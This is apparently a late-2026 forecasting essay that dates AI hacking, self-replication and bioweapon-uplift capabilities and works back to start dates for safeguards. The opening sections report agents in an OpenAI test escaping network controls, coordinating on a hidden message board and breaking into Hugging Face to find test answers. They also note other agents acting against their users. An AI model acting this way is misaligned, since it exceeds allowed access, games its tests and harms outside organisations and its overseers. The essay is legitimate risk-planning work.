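The agents were taking internal hacking tests with reduced safeguards. They got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents also got into systems belonging to a Modal Labs customer and a user of another service.

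The agents were apparently looking for answers to the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously.

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and a contractor from Redwood Research to investigate, and they published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 of them had attacked Hugging Face over six days, as the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to help the group.

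OpenAI limited the investigation to the week of the attack and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The researchers had too much data to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the researchers admitting that they might not have noticed if the model had lied to them. Hjalmar Wijk of METR said that the AI analysis tended to accept the rogue agents' explanations.

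The incident is strong evidence for dating cyberattack capability. Small (2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". Hugging Face was a real company with real defences, and the main model involved was no larger than one that later failed every run on Zero Energy. A large group of agents can apparently succeed where a single run fails, so the tests may understate what attackers could do with many agents at once.

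It is weaker evidence about replication, because the agents kept running on OpenAI's computers and OpenAI could have stopped them by ending the tests. They did not need to take their weights elsewhere, pay for machines or survive an attempt to delete them.

But the incident does suggest that defenders can be slow. An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board about a month before 27 June. On that date a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff looked into it and decided that the test could continue. The agents had at least five weeks between the first sighting and the attack. If an escaped model needed ten days to set up each new copy, a single copy could make three more in that time. Staff who know what to look for will presumably act sooner next time, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the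 behaviour.

Other developers have reported similar behaviour, though Amodei considers the incidents less severe. In May, METR had already documented 44 cases across four companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In a routine AISI test, agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why Claude Mythos 5 had tried to reach a target by attacking software the target relied on. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models.

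These cases make AISI's 2025 finding of no spontaneous replication less reassuring. A model with no drive to survive may still copy itself because extra copies would help it finish a task, much as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to do better on a test.

Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with those of six months earlier. That is a personal impression. The missing parts, keeping control of machines and surviving removal, could be much harder than what the agents managed. She also expects extremely rapid capability gains by February 2027, and the Zero Energy result is consistent with that so far.

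### Verdicts and planning dates

| Prediction | Made by | Date | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models could greatly strengthen a state's ability to attack | Amodei | 2025 to 2028 | Partly met |
| Models "pretty close" to replicating and surviving in the wild | Amodei | 2025 to 2028 | Partly met |
| No model released in 2026 solves Zero Energy | AISI | End of 2026 | Wrong |
| Open-weight models match GPT-6 Astra at hacking | Haigh | During 2027 | Open |
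| Swarm able to take over the internet | Amodei | March to September 2027 | Open |
| AI-powered attacks on UK critical infrastructure | NCSC | Late 2028 | Open |

Amodei's prediction about states counts as only partly met because no published test measures how much the Astra models would add to what a state's own hackers can do. AISI did not study help to human attackers. A state that got hold of either model without safeguards would very probably gain a lot, since it could run thousands of attacks at once for a few hundred dollars each. If the verdict depended on capability alone, "met" would be reasonable.

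Models have copied themselves in tests and can break into the machines they would need to replicate. They could be described as "pretty close" to autonomous replication, but they have not yet shown that they can survive in the wild while people try to remove them.

The infrastructure prediction comes from NCSC's *Cyber chief* and covers two years. If the benefits system counts as critical infrastructure, the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions has arguably already fulfilled it. An attack that cut off power or water would be a clearer case.

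Planners should treat the ability to break into a hardened network without active defenders as already here. For the rest, these dates are defensible:

| Capability | Planning date |
|---|---|
| Open-weight model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra | April 2027 |
| Model that reliably breaks into networks with active defenders | July 2027 |
| Model that replicates and survives attempts to remove it | September 2027 |

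The April date uses the longer end of AISI's recent range for open-weight models. For defended networks, the best guide is how quickly models have progressed on cyber ranges. About five months passed between the first success on a weakly defended network and the release of a model that could beat a hardened one. July 2027 is ten months after that release, enough time for two more advances of that size, or one if progress is half as fast.

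September 2027 is the least certain date. By then, models should have been close to the top of RepliBench for some months, and attackers should have had capable open-weight models since spring. It is also the end of the period in which Amodei thinks a swarm could build a lasting botnet. But nobody has good data on how long a copy would survive, and defenders may be quick enough to stop it spreading. In that case the capability could easily take until the end of 2028, or later if companies harden their networks.

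## Dating help with biological weapons

AISI can estimate when models gain a hacking ability by building a network and letting models attack it. Biological weapons have no equivalent test, because it would require having someone make a weapon. Evaluators therefore use substitutes, from written questions to laboratory work with harmless organisms. The most realistic substitutes are slow and expensive, so few are run, and the models tested are out of date by the time the results appear.

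Anthropic distinguishes two levels of danger. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

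### From written tests to real laboratories

Knowledge tests cost the least to run of the indirect measures of whether a model can help with biological weapons. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods for pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons. Models' knowledge can help people, at least with computer-based tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study from this year in which novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate across eight sets of such tasks as those with only the internet.

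The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the nonprofit SecureBio, is closer to laboratory practice, with 322 questions on troubleshooting experiments. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen leading virologists averaged 22% on portions of the test in 2025. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of experts on questions in their own specialties. In a Scale AI study from February 2026, novices using models scored 28%, while the latest models scored 55 to 61% by themselves. Novices apparently achieved only about half of what a model could do alone, though differences between the models may explain some of the gap.

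The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) can no longer show when models get better at helping with biological weapons. Models outscored the experts on it in early 2025, and the differences between the newest models are too small to mean much. In September 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1, 59% for Mythos 5 and 55% for Opus 5, but Opus 5 had scored higher than Mythos 5 on an earlier version of the test.

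In planning exercises, people write a protocol or a plan, with or without a model, and experts grade the result. In January 2024 OpenAI ran one with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. By April 2026 the effect was much clearer. Anthropic tested 33 biologists with doctorates, and those using its models scored 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, but the graders judged none of the plans fully workable.

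In another Anthropic exercise, reported in September, five teams had 16 hours to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team had a biologist and a specialist in using language models. The biologists were plant disease experts on two teams and general microbiologists on the other three. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell them from the general teams, and the best general team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how much AI contributed to these results.

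#### The Active Site trial

A plan still has to work in the laboratory. Earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants or covered only a short piece of work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Active Site gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, using a harmless virus, on five basic tasks that together resemble making a virus. All had internet access, and half also had the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with no safety filters running.

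Four of the 77 people with models finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). But the people with models were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

The trial was too small to prove that models don't help novices, though many people took it as proof. With about 76 people in each group and a 6.6% success rate without AI, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if models more than tripled that rate, to around 22%. Detecting a doubling would have taken about 320 people in each group.

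The trial also used models that are now old. It began on 26 June 2025, and its results came out on 18 February 2026. GPT-5, which OpenAI released during the trial, is now 24 points below the ECI record. Nobody has published a comparable trial with late-2026 models, or one with trained biologists.

### Why developers acted in 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards before this trial produced any results. In May 2025 Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, which it calls a precaution, because its tests meant it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. For the same reason, OpenAI rated its models "High" for biology under its Preparedness Framework from mid-2025. Hindustan Times reports that Google also added precautions that year.

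May 2025 is therefore when the evidence stopped showing that models were safe. The capability may have arrived around then, or models may still lack it. Amodei wrote that, as of mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements showed models "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. Active Site's interval, for models from the same months, is consistent with a doubling on a typical laboratory task but not with a tripling. The two measurements cover different work, so both could be right.

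A safeguard can also leave some conversations uncovered after it is announced. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, citing Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Planners who treat a safeguard as ready when it is announced can be wrong by most of a year.

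### Help for trained experts and states

Developers have since turned their attention to CB-2. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below this level, but said this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September. Biology experts who tried to plan catastrophes with the model gave it a median score of 2 for uplift, on a scale where 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time and 4 means it is as useful as a world-leading specialist. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4. According to Anthropic, the model rarely produced original ideas, overlooked practical obstacles until challenged, and made mistakes that only a skilled user would catch. But it matched the best of 57 human specialists on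 a well-defined task, designing RNA sequences to get a high score.

The main things models lack for CB-2 are originality and judgement. Both are hard to check, and neither has a trend line that a planner could extend.

Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes its system card on another 16-hour exercise. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Sixteen hours is two working days, so by that estimate the model made the teams more than seven times as fast. But no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agrees that the model is below CB-2 but wants to know what score would have put it above. Anthropic should answer that, because nobody can forecast when a model will cross a threshold without knowing where the threshold is.

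The verdicts also depend on only a few people. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR points out that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, with only three on chemical weapons. Two of those three rated the model about as useful as a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it zero.

Trained people are already trying to use models for worrying research. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic published in September. In one, a user affiliated with a military research institute wanted help with a grant application for work that would make a virus spread more easily. When Claude refused, the user tried to reach less restricted models through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Anthropic blocked the accounts but could not establish what the users intended, since vaccine research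 uses many of the same methods. In *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (CBS News, 2026), the company says only that the work "could support biological weapons development".

Users like these may gain more from AI than the novices in the trial did. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that even basic university training in biology helps people ask precise questions and judge the answers. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI agents can now do some biological design work themselves, which lets experts try far more designs.

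### The dispute over hands-on skill

Sceptics think the main barrier is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing a job and can't easily write down. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, accepts that models speed up research and planning. Most of the remaining steps are physical, and all of them have to work. If each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, all seven succeed less than 1% of the time. Olvera also notes that Active Site's trial was easier than the real task, because its virus was simpler than influenza and nobody had to turn it into a weapon.

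The same arithmetic gives a much larger effect if models help with every step. If a model makes success at a step 1.4 times as likely, as in Active Site's pooled estimate, a 50% chance becomes about 70%. Help with two of the seven steps would then raise the chance of completing all seven only to about 1.5%, but help with every step would raise it to about 8%, more than ten times the chance without a model. Olvera's conclusion therefore depends on models being little use for most of the physical steps.

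Amodei expects models to be useful for this work, and worries that one could guide an ordinary person through it over weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone repair a computer. The trial gives this idea some support. About 60% of participants with models uploaded images for analysis, and the models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells. On another task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. By the end, participants found the models less helpful than they had in the second week, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

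SecureBio and RAND have since analysed the trial's transcripts and, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, found that models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. This weakens the sceptics' case considerably, because developers can fix bad advice even though a better model won't improve users' manual skills. They had not fixed it completely by September, when Anthropic's testers still found errors that inexperienced users failed to notice.

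The argument for acting early doesn't depend on settling this. Amodei points out that people with the skill to cause a pandemic rarely want to, and that AI could give the skill to people who do. He thinks an attack is unlikely to come as soon as one is possible, but that the risk is serious when added up over millions of people and several years. Suppose, for illustration, that safeguards cut the yearly chance of an attack that killed a million people by a tenth of a percentage point. They would save 1,000 lives a year on average. Anthropic's filters account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models.

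Safeguards also hinder science. Claude Fable 5 refuses dual-use biology questions entirely, according to Leong, and many of the people asking them are presumably working on treatments. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* also points out that the warnings rest on limited evidence. David Manheim, a researcher Transformer interviewed, thinks the first question to ask about terrorism is "why there is so little of it".

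The absence of an AI-assisted biological attack so far is weak evidence for either side. If open-weight models lagged as far behind in biology as they did in hacking in 2025, anyone could have downloaded a model as good as Claude Opus 4, and removed its safeguards, by about March 2026. Even if such a model could guide a novice to a weapon, and someone would use it for an attack once every five years on average, there would still be an 86% chance of seeing no attack in the nine months since then.

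Better trials could change minds. Sceptics should become more worried if novices using current models completed the core tasks at three or four times the rate of a control group, or if people with some biology training did much better with a model than without one. Those who are already worried should become less so if people kept failing even when transcripts showed that the model's advice was right, in trials large enough to rule out a 1.5-fold improvement. It would help if both sides said in advance which results would change their views. Parry, Williams and colleagues did something like this for the Active Site trial in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They asked 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result, and then asked how the real one changed their views.

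### Verdicts and a planning range

| Prediction | Made by | Date | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Substantial risk" that models without safeguards supply every missing step towards a biological weapon | Amodei | July 2025 to July 2026 | Partly met |
| Biological risks "may soon follow" those in cybersecurity | Amodei | None given | Open |

Amodei's 2023 prediction was right about the risk. Leading developers could not rule that risk out at the start of the period his prediction covered, and by June 2026 Anthropic believed that a model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. But the capability he predicted remains unproven. Nobody has shown a model supplying all the steps to someone who then carried them out, and the only large laboratory trial from that period was inconclusive.

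For planning, these ranges are defensible. Both assume a model without safeguards:

| Capability | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Guides a novice with a science degree to a known weapon (CB-1) | May 2025 | End of 2028 |
| Replaces scarce experts in developing a new weapon (CB-2) | January 2027 | End of 2030 |

Planners should treat CB-1 as already here, as Anthropic does. The late date for CB-1 applies if hands-on skill is the main barrier and coaching lowers it slowly. CB-2 could come with the next major model, since Anthropic already found the CB-2 decision difficult in June and has restricted access to dual-use research biology on its strongest models as a precaution. It could take until 2030 if models keep improving slowly at originality and judgement. Both late dates are judgement calls, because one laboratory trial can't show a trend.

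The two ranges are about three and a half and four years wide, compared with six months for an open-weight model that matches GPT-6 Astra at hacking and 15 months for autonomous replication.

A second laboratory trial would probably narrow the range of dates more than anything else. If Active Site or another group started one in January 2027 and worked at the same speed as in the first trial, it would have results by about September.

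## Working back from expected dates to start dates

A planner who has expected dates for AI hacking, replication and biological weapons capabilities can subtract each safeguard's lead time and a safety margin to find when work on it has to start. For several of the most important safeguards, that date has already passed.

### How long safeguards take

Anyone who wants to build a virus from an AI model's instructions needs DNA, which laboratories can order from specialist suppliers. A supplier can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The need for this became obvious in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from chemicals. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps. The US health department issued the first comprehensive federal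 guidance in 2010, and the Biden administration added a framework in 2024, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*.

In May 2025 the White House said it would revise or replace that framework within 90 days. The deadline passed on 3 August without new guidance, which left the current standards unclear, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*. The new policy came out on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027, according to the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The revision therefore took 18 months instead of 90 days, and the policy will take full effect 29 months after the White House announced the revision.

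The policy covers only people and institutions that take federal research money. Their suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA), and benchtop machines that print DNA must refuse any job that an approved screener hasn't authorised. Screening everyone's orders requires a law. The U.S. Senate's *S. 3741* (2026), introduced by one Republican and one Democrat in January 2026, would give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules, as the advocacy group ARI (2026) explains. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a similar House bill and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027. If Congress did so in March 2027, the rules would be due in March 2028, 26 months after the Senate bill was introduced, and suppliers would still need time to comply.

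Even then some suppliers would probably miss dangerous orders. The biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). An attacker needs only one supplier that misses the order, so the plan also depends on keeping attackers from finding out which suppliers would.

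Protecting a model's weights from theft by a leading state takes about as long. RAND's scale for this kind of security ends at Security Level 5 (SL5), which is meant to hold off the most advanced state attackers. In its report on protecting weights, RAND warned that if AI improved rapidly, adequate security would require investment "starting today", well beyond what companies were on course to make. Writing in *Security* in May, Thiergart (2025) described a task force of about 40 people from across the industry that aimed to give US developers the option of SL5 within three years. The think tank IFP proposed a government-led effort lasting two to three years, covering hardware, software, staff, buildings and day-to-day security operations.

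Those are targets, and companies could take longer to use the option than the task force takes to create it. Official guidance is still at an early stage; *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, was only a first public draft in July.

Replacing encryption is slower still. NIST asked cryptographers in 2016 for methods that would resist quantum computers, and it published the first standards in 2024. Britain's NCSC wants organisations to finish switching by 2035, 19 years after the work began. A mathematical discovery by an AI could break current encryption sooner, and might require different replacements. An eavesdropper can also record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, so if a message has to stay secret for ten years, its sender must switch ten years before the old method fails.

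Software patches can be much quicker. In 2021 the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave civilian federal agencies two weeks, by default, to fix newly catalogued flaws that attackers were already using. A power company may need far longer if it has to shut down equipment to install a patch. Nobody can start fixing a flaw before finding it, but organisations can prepare in advance to patch quickly by finding out what software they run, hiring staff and arranging backup equipment.

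Evaluations take months. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, and Active Site's laboratory trial took eight months from its first session to publication. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, guessed that testing a new way to monitor or control AI takes at least as much work as inventing it. If so, a team that expects to spend six months developing a monitoring system should plan for at least a year of work, including testing.

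Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, is the hardest to schedule. Some of it has to happen in sequence, because researchers need the answer to one question before they can ask the next. The philosopher Toby Ord called this "serial depth" in his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. A project with five such steps of six months each takes two and a half years, and hiring more people may shorten each step only a little. Ord wasn't sure how much this matters. The examples he knew from business needed a head start of two years at most.

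The table subtracts these lead times from planning dates in the two previous sections, without any safety margin. For new biological weapons, it uses the earliest date in the range.

| Safeguard | Lead time | Capability and planning date | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening for federally funded buyers | 29 months | Help with new biological weapons, January 2027 | August 2024 |
| DNA screening for all buyers | At least 26 months | Help with new biological weapons, January 2027 | November 2024 |
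| Laboratory trial with current models | 8 months | Help with new biological weapons, January 2027 | May 2026 |
| SL5 security for model weights | 36 months | Replication that survives removal, September 2027 | September 2024 |
| Cyber range with active defenders | 5 months | Breaking into defended networks, July 2027 | February 2027 |

Only the cyber range can still start on time. It will probably take longer than Zero Energy did, because AISI would have to add human or AI defenders that respond to attacks.

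### A worked schedule

The table gives each arrival a single date, but a forecast is a spread of dates. In an invented example, a capability might have a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by the end of 2028 and 90% by the end of 2032, and the safeguard might take 18 months to build. This spread, with its long tail of late dates, fits 80,000 Hours' view that the forces driving AI progress should last until at least 2028 and meet bottlenecks around 2030.

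A planner who wants a 90% chance of being ready must finish by mid-2027, when the capability has only a 10% chance of having arrived, so work had to start around the end of 2025. For a 50% chance of being ready, work can start as late as mid-2027.

If the pace of progress doubles from today, the time left before each of these dates halves. The 50% date, now about 25 months away at the end of 2028, would move to mid-December 2027. The safeguard would still take 18 months, so a planner who had almost seven months to spare before starting would be almost six months late.

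| Chance of being ready in time | Safeguard ready by | Latest start | Latest start if the pace doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Mid-2027 | End of 2025 | September 2025 |
| 50% | End of 2028 | Mid-2027 | June 2026 |
| 10% | End of 2032 | Mid-2031 | June 2028 |

Planners should not halve the time again if their forecast already assumes the faster pace.

Which row to use depends on the cost of being late compared with the cost of being early. Let F be the chance that the capability has arrived by the time the safeguard is ready. Finishing one month later means another month of exposure if the capability is already here, which has probability F. If it isn't here yet, finishing later saves a month of running a safeguard that nobody needs. The two balance when

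> F = cost of an idle month / (cost of an idle month + cost of an exposed month)

If an exposed month is nine times as bad as an idle one, F is 10%, the top row. If they are equally bad, F is 50%. For a safeguard against pandemics the ratio could be in the thousands, and by the formula, the safeguard should then be ready before the capability has any realistic chance of arriving. Choosing an early date this way already allows for uncertainty about arrival, so the safety margin only has to cover delays in building.

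### When the start date has passed

In this example, a planner who starts today will finish the safeguard in early June 2028. If the chance of arrival rises evenly between mid-2027 and the end of 2028, the capability has a 34% chance of arriving before then. Waiting until mid-2027 to start raises that chance to 50% and the expected time without protection from 2.8 months to 5.7. (The expected time is the sum, month by month, of the chance that the capability has arrived while the safeguard is still unfinished.) A planner who has missed the ideal start date therefore has reason to start as soon as possible.

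A partial measure can help until the full one is ready. The new DNA policy is one such measure, since suppliers with both federal and private customers may decide to screen everyone. Suppose the planner in our example can also put a measure in place within six months that stops half the danger. That cuts the expected exposure from 2.8 months to the equivalent of about 1.5. The full safeguard would save about twice as much if it were ready that soon, but it will take a year longer.

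Planners can also look for a faster substitute. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 sites that only run finished models. These sites would be divided into isolated parts, use data diodes (hardware that lets data through in only one direction), and use mathematical methods to check that critical components work as intended. RAND says governments could build them today with proven technology, mainly for national security and emergency response. Such a site could protect a government's copy of a model years before every developer reaches SL5, but it would not protect a model during training, when the weights are spread across a much larger cluster that researchers need to use.

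Hobbhahn recommends similar triage for developers. He thought they probably couldn't carry out all of RAND's SL5 recommendations within two or three years, so security teams would have to choose among them. One of his cheaper suggestions is to give a company's own security staff each new model about three months before customers get it, so they can use it to attack the company's systems and fix the weaknesses they find.

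If nothing else will be ready, the only option left is to delay the capability. Hobbhahn wrote his plan for an imaginary company that would accept a delay of at most three months. In the worked example, a three-month delay reduces the chance of being late from 34% to 28%. That is useful, but a company that has missed its start date by a year would need a much longer delay to make up for it. Delay also depends on what rivals do and on whether the company has decided in advance what would trigger it.

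### Dividing effort between early and late arrival

Besides scheduling individual safeguards, planners have to decide how to divide people and money between preparing for dangerous AI that arrives soon and preparing for it to take a decade or more. The two cases call for different work. A new PhD programme in AI safety will produce no graduates in time if dangerous AI arrives in 2028, but if it arrives in 2038, the programme could matter more than anything its founders might have done themselves.

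Ord's 2014 essay starts with a problem he calls nearsightedness, which is that people know less about a danger's form the further away it is. They may therefore work on the wrong problem, or on one that later tools would make easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. Work that depends on seeing the real system should therefore wait until the system is close.

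Other work gains from an early start. Ord's main examples are choosing a direction, building skills and organisations, and attracting more people and money. A wrong direction wastes more work the longer people follow it, and someone who learns a skill sooner can use it for longer. Growth can compound, and he guessed that an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He also favoured early research when it helps people choose a direction or convinces other scientists that the problem is real.

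When he wrote this, experts in one survey gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, so he recommended spending the next decade mostly on direction and growth. That decade ended in 2024. Planners can now see real systems with many of the abilities he was worried about, and much of the case for waiting no longer holds. His argument still applies to risks from systems far beyond today's, and to people choosing between a quick project and one that will produce results in ten years.

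*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to do more direct work early, even when the danger is unlikely to arrive soon. Only people working now can help with a danger that comes soon, while future researchers can also help with one that comes later. If each extra year of work adds less than the one before, work on the neglected early case can be worth more.

His model assumes that nobody knows how hard the problem is, so the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work done. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200. The value of an extra unit of work on early arrival, compared with late arrival, is

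> p(early)/p(late) × n(early)/n(late) × r(late)/r(early)

In this formula, p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work will be to it, and r is the total work the problem will have received by the time a solution is needed. Cotton-Barratt collected guesses from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, counting the next 20 years as early and the following 50 as late. The median guesses were that the early case was 0.22 times as likely as the late one and that today's work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it. The late case was expected to receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these guesses an extra unit of direct work was about three times as valuable if it went to the early case.

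A second version of the model assumes that existing work attracts new work in proportion to how much people have already done. This reverses the result, making work on the late case about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early case. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two versions. The guesses came from only five to eight people and varied widely. One guess was that early arrival is 1.7 times as likely as late arrival. Using that figure in the first version makes work on the early case about 25 times as valuable.

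The assumption of logarithmic returns also gives a simple rule for dividing a fixed amount of effort. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of early and late arrival, and let L₁ and L₂ measure how much effort matters in each case. If x is the share of effort that goes to early arrival, the total benefit is

> p₁L₁ log(x) + p₂L₂ log(1 − x)

The best split is the one where moving a little more effort in either direction gains nothing, which happens when p₁L₁/x = p₂L₂/(1 − x). Solving for x gives

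> early share = p₁L₁ / (p₁L₁ + p₂L₂)

Suppose early arrival has a 40% chance and late arrival 60%, and effort matters twice as much in the early case. The early case then gets (0.4 × 2) / (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.8/1.4, or 57% of the effort, even though it is less likely. If effort mattered equally in both cases, the early case would get 40%.

The rule covers all the work that will ever go into the two cases, including work by people who haven't joined the field yet. Suppose 100 people can work on the problem now, and late arrival would leave time for another 50 to join. The early share is 57% of 150, or 86 people, all of whom have to come from the 100 working today. Cotton-Barratt makes this point about the special position of people working now. The point is weaker for jobs that newcomers can't take over later, such as founding the organisation that will train them.

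Logarithmic returns also describe some safeguards poorly. If returns didn't diminish at all, the best plan would put everything into early arrival, because 0.8 is more than 0.6. Some projects are worth little until they're finished. Half the money for a secure data centre doesn't buy half the security, so a funder should pay for such a project in full or leave it out.

#### How much effort matters in each case

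The hardest number to estimate is L. The research organisation Forethought calls it "leverage", meaning the expected impact of a strategy if a given arrival date is right (*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, 2026). Forethought argues that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the rest of the future then goes well. Its two estimates put the value of that future 30 to 50% higher if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a very fast early transition makes it easier for a small group to seize power. This weighs against the common assumption that leverage is higher if AI arrives soon because the risk is greater and fewer people are working on it.

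Suppose, in the example, that work on early arrival reduces the risk of takeover twice as much as work on late arrival, but success is worth 30 to 50% more in the late case. L₁ then falls from 2 to between 1.3 and 1.5. For a planner with these probabilities, the early share falls from 57% to between 47% and 51%, which is still close to an even split. Forethought calls its numbers rough, and many of the inputs are guesses about politics decades from now.

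The best choice also depends on who is choosing. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the version of the note posted for discussion, advises well-informed researchers and policymakers who can start direct work immediately to plan for early arrival. It advises funders to plan for arrival around 2035, because new projects can't usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two.

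Saving money for later has its own risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* estimated that money in the effective altruism movement, which pays for a good deal of AI safety research, had grown by about 37% a year from 2015 to 2021. It named the FTX Foundation as a crucial funder, but FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The study didn't account for that bankruptcy and still concluded that funders should probably be spending more now.

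In *Broad timelines* (March 2026), Ord gives a median date of 2038 for AI that could transform the world, with an 80% range from three to a hundred years away. He wants governments to prepare much more for early arrival, but worries that people who already work on AI safety may be relying on it too heavily. A book, for example, takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI only a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that AI arrives first.

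One reader replied that most people should focus on early arrival anyway, since that work tends to remain useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less often useful if AI comes early. That seems right for monitoring systems and evaluations, which developers will need whenever AI arrives. The argument is less convincing for work that depends on today's companies, politicians or training methods, which may have changed by 2035. Ord told Robert Wiblin in August that work on early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, though he still wanted a balance.

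### Plans for early arrival

Hobbhahn's plan is for a company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and won't slow down much. He assumed that safety research would produce no breakthroughs and that governments would do little, so the plan uses improved versions of existing tools. He set two minimum goals. The first is that developers keep the weights secure against all but the strongest states by the time AI can replace a top researcher. The second is that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research is not successfully "scheming", which means secretly working against its developers.

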